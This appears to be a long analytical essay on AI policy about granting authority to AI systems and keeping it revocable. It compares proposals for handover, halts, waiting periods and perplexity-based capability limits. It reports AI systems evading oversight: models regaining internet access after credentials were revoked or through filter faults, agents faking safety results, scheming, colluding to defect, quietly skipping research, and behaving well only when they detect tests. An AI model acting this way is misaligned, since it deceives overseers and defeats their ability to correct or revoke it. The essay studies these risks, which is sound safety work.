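Rost's framework has a circularity problem, which he discusses. He took its conditions from democratic theory and applied them to a system he defined as beyond human understanding, so a bad result was likely. Rost replies that the framework isn't rigged, because it gives mixed results for existing institutions. That is fair, but he also calls a difference in ability "radical" when it is large enough to break the mechanisms of oversight. His analysis is therefore a good guide to what people would lose at that point, but it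 can't show how large the difference would have to be or when a real delegate would reach it.

Corrigibility matters most for revocation, and Rost doesn't class it as a structural failure. His historical example is Cincinnatus, whom Rome made dictator in 458 BC with a six-month limit. Cincinnatus won the war in sixteen days and resigned. A well-aligned delegate might likewise give its authority back. But Rost notes that Roman dictators lived in a society that expected them to step down and could punish them for refusing. A superintelligence might be beyond such pressure, though he leaves open the possibility that its own reasoning would lead it to accept correction.

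The AI researcher Max Harms proposes to train for this directly. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms describes making deference to human control an AI's only objective, so that no other value gives it a reason to resist. Developers would reward models for being willing to shut themselves down or surrender power, for example. If the training worked, r would be high even with a delegate that could win any contest. But the principals would have to know it had worked before the delegate became more powerful than them, and the training would have to carry over to the delegate's successors. The grant would still have to be right the first time. Some people who favour handing over authority early accept that, and want to choose the recipient while they can still test it.

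### Limited tools or a halt

The mildest policy that follows from this view is to give no open-ended authority to a system whose capabilities can grow. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre goes further and recommends that developers build only "Tool AI", which avoids combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. In the cluster example, that might be a program that schedules jobs better than any engineer but can't rent machines or start other agents. He would enforce the limit with caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and with strict liability for those who combine all three properties. Humanity might one day choose to build more "sovereign" systems, driven mainly by their own goals, but Aguirre regards that choice as irreversible and thinks humanity as a whole should make it deliberately.

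*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back superintelligence until developers could build it safely, potentially for decades. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because these could make AI more capable without larger training runs.

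A halt would have large drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would forgo beneficial uses of AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also concede that the political will for an agreement doesn't exist, and that further advances in AI could make an agreement less effective. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book's proposal would effectively outlaw promising progress based on thought experiments. The philosopher William MacAskill, in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, says that its position comes closer to staking humanity's future on a single measure than his own approach of trying many at once.

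These objections are much stronger against a halt than against a ban on open-ended grants. The research company could get most of the benefit of its delegate from a grant with a fixed end and budget, so it would lose little by refusing the open-ended version. A halt gives up far more, and Scher and colleagues justify it on the grounds that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. The case for both policies would be weaker if growth were slower, or if bottlenecks held back even a hostile delegate for years, because revocation might then work when principals needed it.

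## The view that authority should pass early, to a system just capable enough

Some AI safety researchers recommend granting authority to an AI whose capabilities are still growing, even though they accept that the grant may become permanent. They expect human oversight of advanced AI to stop working whatever anyone decides, so they would choose the recipient deliberately, while people can still test it, and pick a system only slightly more capable than the job requires. In a handover, that job includes nearly all the work of building successor AI systems, managing risks and making strategic decisions.

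In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer described the forms a handover could take and the evidence that would justify one. In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny asked which AI should receive the authority, and how much time it would need, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*

### Authority can pass while people still press "approve"

Clymer imagines a researcher whose AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day. The researcher still has to press "approve" before anything is deployed. But reviewing every task in an eight-hour day would leave less than three seconds for each, so if the agents were faking safety results, the researcher wouldn't know. Clymer considers a handover to have happened once AI agents do most of a developer's AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety. By this definition, people could keep approving deployments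 for years after a handover.

Competition pushes companies the same way. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a personal essay by an employee, describes a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its managers have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happened across the economy, people could lose control of commerce without deciding to give it up.

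The essay presents this as an outcome to avoid. Greenblatt and Stastny think avoiding it will become steadily harder, because a developer that checks everything will fall behind and because sufficiently capable systems can't be controlled. They conclude that developers should prepare for a handover. This reasoning is strongest for a company in a close race. A company that could stop making its systems more capable could also keep overseeing them, so the case for an early handover depends heavily on how much time there is.

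### Three forms and two conditions

In a one-time handover, the delegate finishes the whole job, which for Clymer means creating safe superintelligence. In an iterated handover, it only has to build a more capable successor that deserves the same trust, and the successor then does the same. In the third form, people ask an AI adviser whether they should trust it with either of those jobs, and it may run experiments before it answers. A developer that follows the advice has let the AI make the decision. Clymer suggests combining the three forms, partly because people can't judge the advice well unless they understand what the other two jobs would involve.

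Clymer compares a handover with continued human oversight, which is also risky because overseers make mistakes, leak secrets and stop paying attention to alarms. Replacing them improves safety if two conditions hold. The capability condition is that the AI agents are better than the people they replace at everything the job requires, including noticing where they might be wrong. The trust condition is that the agents are about as safe as they appear, and stay that way until the job is done.

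Clymer expects the capability condition to be fairly easy to check. Developers could question the agents and work alongside them for months. They could also train a model without the AI research from a certain year and see whether it rediscovers the results. Trust is harder to establish. Clymer offers four arguments for trusting the agents, which a developer could combine.

The most direct argument is that the agents are aligned. If they behave well in tests that resemble the job, and aren't pretending, it would be odd for their behaviour to change greatly when the job began. They would also have to keep one another from drifting over what might be years of work, which requires agents that don't all fail in the same way. If they were copies of one model, a persuasive bad idea could spread through the whole group, with no human overseers left to object.

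A developer could also try to make misbehaviour difficult for misaligned agents by having them monitor and test one another, so that several would have to defect at nearly the same time. Clymer compares this to the rule of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Most of the country hated him, but he stayed in power for nearly a decade because his opponents struggled to coordinate. Ceaușescu eventually fell, and Clymer expects these controls to break too as agents grow more capable. The controls would need to last only until the agents had built safer successors. But similar AIs might be good at predicting one another, which would make it easier for them to defect together.

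The third argument rests on research done before the handover. AI agents under human supervision would do the equivalent of several years' work on whether to hand over, record every step, and organise the results so that people could check any part separately. If people kept raising objections that the agents had already dealt with, more human research would probably add little. Spot checks are less likely to catch omissions, though. An agent could quietly avoid a promising line of research, and the people sampling its records might never think to ask about it.

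Finally, a developer could give the agents incentives to behave, such as a share in the company or payment for exposing a misaligned agent. The agents would have to believe the promises, and their goals would have to differ from one another's, since agents with the same goals would gain from one another's success. Clymer regards incentives as weaker evidence than the other arguments but easy enough to add.

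Because Clymer's standard is relative, AI agents could meet it and still be very dangerous. They might be safer than an overworked human team that can't follow what is happening, even if nobody can run the project safely. Clymer acknowledges setting aside the absolute level of risk because it would be hard to assess.

### Why a weaker delegate may be safer

Greenblatt and Stastny would first hand over to AIs whose thinking is no better than that of top human experts. Their main reason is the risk of scheming, the kind of deception behind the treacherous turn, which they think is more likely in more capable AIs and harder to catch. Weaker AIs are also easier to supervise on any given task, so developers can train them more accurately. They also do less damage if someone steals them or uses them to seize power.

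A delegate this limited could still be fast enough to deal with urgent dangers, because AIs with expert-level abilities might run more than 30 times as fast as people, in very large numbers. Greenblatt and Stastny also expect the human work before a handover to take longer than the AI work after it. Suppose preparation takes four months, and the first job would take a person 20 months. An AI that works 20 times as fast as a person finishes the job in a month, and one 500 times as fast finishes in about a day. The faster AI would cut the total only from five months to about four, and it might need longer preparation because it would be harder to test.

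The recommendation concerns general ability, and the delegate still has to be very good at work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, such as choosing a strategy or doing conceptual research on alignment. Companies have less commercial reason to train these skills than skills like coding, where success is easy to measure. If companies neglect the harder-to-measure skills, AIs might become dangerous in other ways before any is fit to receive authority. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want developers to work on judgement and conceptual research early.

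They also worry that companies will put off the handover and keep increasing capability, because handing authority to today's model sounds more frightening than training a stronger one. A company that did this would face the same decision later, with less time to test a model that was more likely to deceive it.

### The basin of good deference

The first delegate doesn't have to be perfect if it can improve its successors. Greenblatt and Stastny use the term "basin of good deference" for the range of starting points from which each generation makes the next one more aligned, wiser and better at managing the situation. A delegate that starts inside the basin tends to correct its faults. Clymer uses a similar image of a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but falls out after a large one.

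Suppose, as an invented example, that each generation has a 4% chance of producing a successor that goes badly wrong. The chance of getting through 20 generations without such a failure is about 44%. If each generation instead halves the risk for the next, to 2%, then 1% and so on, the chance is about 92%, and further generations hardly reduce it. If the risk doesn't fall, even a small error rate becomes dangerous when successors arrive quickly.

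A delegate with good intentions could still be outside the basin, because it might increase capability too fast or trust a successor it had misjudged. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but they don't know exactly how it works or how good a delegate has to be to start inside it. They think it's more plausible that the basin is very hard to reach than that it doesn't exist.

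Staying in the basin takes extra work, called a tax, which is measured against the work of making AIs more capable. The tax could be negligible or ten times the capability work. Suppose a new generation takes a month of capability work, and a rival does no safety work. If the tax is 100%, the careful developer needs two months per generation and loses a month of its lead each time, so a three-month lead lasts for three generations. If the tax is 1,000%, the lead runs out during the first. The delegate can gain time by negotiating with rivals, persuading governments to act or sharing its safety methods, so the developer doesn't need to start with the whole lead.

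Greenblatt and Stastny put the chance of success at ">90%?", question mark included, with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month. AIs working 50 times as fast as people would do about four years' work in that month. But the estimate assumes a good start, and the post mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately. If a developer had a 50% chance of making a good start, a good start led to success 90% of the time, and a bad start always failed, the overall chance of success would be 45%. The estimate is also a judgement about systems that nobody had yet tested in this role, so it can't show that a month would be enough.

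### Relying on successors to give authority back

In a handover, people expect the capability gap to grow and accept that they will lose the ability to revoke the grant, at least by force. In the research cluster example, the company would ask whether the system running the cluster in October would return it when asked, rather than whether its engineers could take it back. That system might be several generations removed from the one the company approved.

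Greenblatt and Stastny want people to remain able to revoke the grant. Their delegate would be corrigible to some human group or institution, follow its orders and tell it the truth. It would also try to build successors with the same disposition. They prefer this to an AI that pursues good outcomes on its own judgement, because people could still change course and would still make long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

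If that worked, whether people could revoke the grant would depend on what had gone wrong. An honest delegate that had chosen a bad strategy would stop when told to, so r, the chance that revocation works, might be close to one. After a betrayal, r might be close to zero.

Even if a delegate is honest, its principals may not know when to give it a new order. After it has worked for a few months at 50 times human speed, they might understand too little of its work to notice a bad strategy. Greenblatt and Stastny would have the delegate keep assessing the handover and bring people back in if that seemed better. This helps only while the delegate's judgement is sound, and people may need to step in because it isn't.

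### What people can't test in advance

The advice to choose a system just above the minimum ability is hard to follow because nobody knows the minimum. The delegate might need to learn from small amounts of experience as well as a top human expert does, though Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively think it would not. An AI with that ability could apply it to far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become far more capable than people. If the job required that ability, the weakest AI that could do it would already be dangerous, and much of the advantage of an early handover would disappear. Greenblatt and Stastny say this possibility makes the whole approach look substantially less attractive.

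If the delegate would have five months to work after the handover, developers would have time to give it a long trial of one month. At 50 times human speed, it would do about four years' work in that month. But people might need months or years to judge the result, because checking an argument about strategy or philosophy can take almost as long as producing it. A trial also can't safely include the riskiest parts of the job, such as building a smarter AI.

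Developers could instead test the delegate on a field such as string theory, where human experts can judge its progress, or see whether it can reproduce unpublished alignment research. They could also train models with deliberately weaker supervision and measure how much worse the models behave on tasks the supervisors can't check. In each case, developers would have to infer from the test how the delegate would do the real job. Greenblatt and Stastny expect testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months, and much easier with a few years.

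Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection to Clymer's account. People can train an AI to solve a problem if they can recognise a solution. If they can't tell good alignment research from bad, training may produce an AI that gives them whatever they find convincing. Clymer replied that each step could be small. An AI that faithfully does what a good researcher would do in three months could help build one that does what the researcher would do in six, and so on, with each generation checking the next for deception.

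This moves most of the difficulty to the first AI in the series, because small steps may keep a trustworthy AI trustworthy but can't fix one that was untrustworthy from the start. Another critic asked what developers should do if they catch the first AI reasoning deceptively, since training against the signs might only teach it to hide them. Clymer hoped that developers could use one detection method in training and keep another to check whether the deception was gone, but agreed that preventing deception in the first AI was the main problem.

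### Altman and Brockman's objection

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, object even to a slow handover. Business Today reported that on 18 November 2026 Altman said they strongly disagreed with gradually handing over control to AI, and that preventing it would mean dealing with competitive pressure and with accidental and deliberate transfers of control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control, and proposed agreed limits on capability.

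Their position seems to have hardened during the year. *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Altman had said in an interview that he ultimately wanted an AI system to lead OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in June the company also softened its goal of fully autonomous AI research by March 2028, and now expected AI to do much of the research "in tandem" with people. The change doesn't weaken the objection, but it shows how recently a leading developer was aiming for something close to a handover.

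Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees believed people would and should safely hand over authority to AI, an account the company disputed (Yeni Şafak, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he opposed letting AI govern but often favoured giving it more autonomy in specific tasks, such as designing a cancer drug (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026).

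Greenblatt and Stastny propose a role for AIs between governing and doing specific tasks. People would keep the final say on how the world is run, while AIs would decide how to manage the most serious risks and when to build stronger successors. Altman and Brockman's objection is most persuasive here. A human group that no longer understood the situation might keep its final say only nominally, as Clymer's researcher kept the approval button. Corrigibility would prevent the delegate from exploiting the group's lack of understanding, but it wouldn't restore that understanding.

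Proponents reply that more time would be better but may not be available. Redwood Research's post says that a rushed handover carries huge risks and that gaining time for safety work would be much better. Greenblatt also helped write a plan for gaining that time, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, a decade later than it would otherwise arrive in its scenario. According to ITmedia's Japanese summary, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the plan would hold AI at the level of top human experts while researchers spent years on alignment. Once researchers had confirmed that the AI was safe, AIs would check their own successors, and control of infrastructure and the military would pass to AI.

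An agreement to slow down would therefore remove the reason to hand over early, though in these proponents' view it wouldn't rule out handing over eventually. Without an agreement, a developer that refuses to hand over may end up supervising, in name only, systems it can't follow, or a less careful rival may overtake it. This is a serious reason to have a handover plan ready, but a weaker reason to use it as soon as a delegate seems good enough, because an early handover gives up months in which a rival might stumble or governments might step in. The developer is also a poor judge of whether time has run out. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that some company leaders would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no such risk.

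## The view that capability growth should be slowed and authority renewed in steps

The case for an early handover is based on the expectation that AI will soon surpass the people who oversee it. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed limiting how fast that happens. If the capability gap grows slowly enough, people can grant authority in small steps and still take it back when they decide on the next step.

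In the model of the revocation window, slowing growth delays the last date to begin a response more than improving defences does. In the research cluster example, doubling the failure threshold moves that date from month 6 to month 10, while lengthening the gap's doubling time from four months to eight moves it to month 18. A company can freeze its own delegate, but it can't slow the vendor that will build the delegate's successor. The proposals therefore target AI developers and the governments that could regulate them.

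### Anthropic's waiting period

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes principles for a law and describes what Anthropic is doing voluntarily. Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

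His main tool for slowing growth is a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new model to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days after a large advance in capability. A regulator could extend that period, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on each model that advances the frontier, counted from the end of training. During that time, staff can still use the new model for safety and security research once the company has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

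Amodei says AI can't yet build its successors without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to soon. He argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*).

Suppose the company in the cluster example developed AI models itself and used the cluster for that work. A waiting period would keep each new model off the cluster's account for two weeks. During that time, the company could examine the model and reject it without having to revoke any authority. This could help much more than adding two weeks to the revocation window, but only if two weeks were enough to find a problem. In the example, the company took three months to notice that its delegate was behaving badly.

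Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is inadequate. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, as UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

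### How much time a waiting period buys

Suppose each generation of AI doubles the capability gap. The first generation takes four months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The table shows how many months the gap would take to grow if a rule also set a minimum time for each generation:

| Growth in the gap | No rule | 14-day minimum | 60-day minimum | 90-day minimum |
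|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (three doublings) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| 64-fold (six doublings) | 7.9 | 8.4 | 13.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,024-fold (ten doublings) | 8.0 | 10.3 | 21.8 | 30.6 |

The 14-day rule first slows development in the fifth generation, when the gap is 16 times its starting size. A company whose failure threshold was eight times the starting gap would gain no time from the 14-day rule and about a month from the 60-day rule.

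The rule helps much more against runaway growth. Without it, the last seven of the gap's ten doublings take less than a month in total. With a 60-day minimum for each doubling, they take almost 14 months. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from speeding out of control.

But a waiting period sets such a minimum only if building the next generation depends on the newest model, and researchers may be able to carry on with an older one. Suppose each model does research twice as fast as its predecessor, and the best model that has finished its 60-day wait keeps working while newer ones are held back. Six doublings then take about 11.5 months instead of 14, and the sixth takes only about two weeks. If all work on the next generation had to stop during each wait, six doublings would take almost 18 months.

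Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued using a deployed AI that was only slightly behind. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't delay superintelligence by that much in their current form. The exact delays depend on one model of how AI speeds up research, but the weakness they identify would affect any waiting period that left a nearly equal AI in use.

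### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

A waiting period slows the growth of the gap but doesn't limit it. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits that would cap its size. Like Aguirre, they think that even a perfectly aligned system could move beyond human control, but they would approach superintelligence through a series of thresholds rather than abandon the present path.

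In OpenAI's proposal, the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques, and as human abilities grew. Before passing a threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, or how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. In a post accompanying the essay, which NDTV Profit reproduces in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming.

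If developers kept the gap below the failure threshold, the revocation window would never close. A limit could therefore achieve more than a waiting period, but someone would have to know roughly where the threshold was and recognize when AI was approaching it. As Diario TI observes in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Altman and Brockman don't say in their essay where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

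Others who want people to stay in control have run into the same difficulty. Barak hopes that people can use monitoring and aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones below the level at which they could endanger the world. thezvi writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that this would require capping the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement a cap.

### The dispute over perplexity

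Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, and researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

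Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that most AI methods draw on the intelligence a model gains from being trained to predict a very large body of data. Better prediction should therefore reveal progress that a test of one skill might miss. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

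Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index from the research group Epoch AI:

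| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where three successive Sonnet models scored 130, 133 and 140 although their losses hardly differed.

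Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target, and that a limit on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Flawed rewards in reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking, so the limit might make the resulting systems harder to align. Developers could also spend the time finding better ways to train models, as Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

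Some evidence even suggests that larger pretrained models behave better. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautioned that models have also become better at recognising tests, so the lower scores may partly reflect good behaviour that occurs only during testing.

Measuring capability by loss also has practical problems. Faisal explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so one can compare the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves but not their heights. Companies could also cheat. In an extreme example from Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), a company trains a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give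 any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would look incapable by this measure. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in training.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call an overhang. If a rule stops companies from training better models but lets them keep discovering better methods, the unused discoveries pile up. A company that broke the rule, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Waiting periods have a similar problem, because they leave finished models unused. While a limit holds, the gap may grow so slowly that a long response time seems safe to a principal, but the gap could jump when the limit ends.

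They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal. They argue that even a temporary slowdown gives people time, and that an overhang is harmful on balance only if the faster growth later does more harm than the extra time does good. They also expect that once companies had a shared standard, they could amend it.

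The two companies disagree less than this dispute suggests. Pachocki wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements, and Kaplan offered to work on shared ones. Kaplan's list of measurements includes benchmarks of finished models, how much AI is speeding up research, and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. The evasion tests are the most relevant to revocation, because perplexity measures only the AI's side of the capability gap and covers many abilities that would not help it resist its principals.

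### Why authority would grow in steps

Slower growth preserves the power to revoke only if people don't give that power away. This view therefore favours staged grants, which give authority in limited steps that end unless the principal renews them. A principal who is unsure or has stopped paying attention gets the authority back by default, provided that some mechanism actually ends the delegate's access.

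Anthropic takes a similar approach in Claude's constitution (2026), which describes the character and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. The company expects to let AIs do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour improves. It considers granting them irrevocable forms of high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid doing so for now wherever possible.

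The constitution's distinction is hard to apply because few grants are irrevocable when they are made. In January, the grant in the cluster example would have looked like an ordinary expansion of trust. To apply the distinction, a principal has to ask whether a grant could become irrevocable before its next review.

How much the gap grows during a grant depends on the rate of capability growth. If the gap doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold during a three-month grant. If it doubles every 12 days, it grows almost 200-fold. Even if the grant's dates and permissions were the same in both cases, the principal would be renewing it for a very different delegate. Shorter grants can compensate for some acceleration, but people can't usefully review a system every few days if they need a month to decide. Slowing capability growth keeps the steps long enough for people to make real decisions.

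### Limits that companies set for themselves

A voluntary slowdown is hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it begins. There is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the disclosure doesn't show how much the delay slowed the company, and Anthropic itself will decide when the security and alignment work is good enough.

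The 14-day rule has a further weakness, because Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work. For example, the company is revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, and this work might make the next model more capable as well as safer. The exemption for security work creates a different risk, because it can give the newest and least understood model access to the systems meant to contain it. Skill at finding flaws in those systems is part of the capability gap. Fixing the flaws may still be worth that risk, but a model doing this work already has some authority during its waiting period.

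Amodei accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His proposed law would require developers to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would have government agencies or licensed third parties test it. The law would also require embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They could see which projects were using a new model and judge whether those projects really were safety work.

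Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators, including staff from METR, who measured how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but says that companies haven't delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits would do much unless they had real legal consequences. If an evaluator finds that a company has broken a waiting period, someone needs the power to act on that finding.

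The other main objection is that slowing down can put a company behind its competitors. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after an internal model gained internet access during training through a fault in its network filters. It resumed training 11 days later, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position and that it has been making such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It proposes shared thresholds, which would let a company be cautious without falling behind.

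However, an agreement between companies may bring legal trouble. Infobae reports that after the heads of several AI companies backed a slowdown in September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to restrict improvements to their products. A law binding every frontier developer should largely avoid this problem and the risk that one company would ignore the agreement. This is a strong argument for Amodei's approach over standards companies set among themselves.

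Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, but they could still face resistance from the White House, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit, and that a draft law Anthropic was promoting in October was much narrower. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The newer proposal could also favour large companies, which can more easily afford evaluators and months of waiting.

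An American law wouldn't bind developers in China. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement on AI safety with China while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 60-day waiting period would shorten that lead by about four months if Chinese developers didn't also slow down. Whether the United States could accept that loss depends on the size of its lead and on whether it can protect its models and methods from theft.

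Some politicians think slowing down is far from enough. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, responded to Amodei that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026)). His objection is persuasive against a waiting period alone, because a gap that grows more slowly can still reach the failure threshold. The extra months help if people use them to raise the threshold or respond faster, which Anthropic hopes to do by moving staff to security and monitoring. If that work falls behind, someone has to be able to stop further growth. Amodei's last principle would let regulators do this by blocking the training or deployment of models whose safeguards didn't match their capabilities.

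## The view that bottlenecks will leave years in which to revoke

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the rest of the world already holds AI back, which would make waiting periods and capability limits matter less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. On that timescale, the company in the research cluster example could notice the rented machines in October, debate what to do until spring and still get its cluster back.

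### Why capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what an AI system can do, from power, which also depends on what people let it control. A model that could run any computer in the world has no power over a company's cluster until somebody gives it an account. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they use this distinction to reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which people couldn't remain in control. In their view, no level of capability by itself makes an AI's authority impossible to revoke, because institutions decide how much power goes with that capability.

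The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point about people in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He notes that physicists don't run the world, and he thinks heads of government are powerful mainly because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them. One reader replied that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share what its copies learn.

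The distinction between capability and power is most reassuring when a system still has little authority. The company's delegate already has an administrator account, a budget and a record of good work, each of which lets it turn capability into power.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their forecast that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a delegate might outgrow the company's engineers in mathematics and still be unable to talk its managers out of a shutdown that they needed. This wouldn't help against a delegate that relied on security flaws, because software can often check whether an attack worked, which lets training improve that skill quickly. The guide also says that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. The OpenAI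 agents that regained internet access in July 2026, after the company had revoked their credentials, are evidence against that.

### How much a bottleneck slows growth

Suppose a research project takes ten days. Designing the experiment, writing the code and analysing the results take nine days, and the training run takes one. If AI does the nine days' work ten times faster, that work takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 1.9, which is about 5.3 times faster than before. Even if the AI's work took no time, the training run would still take a day, so the project would be only ten times faster.

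Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work runs s times faster, then

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

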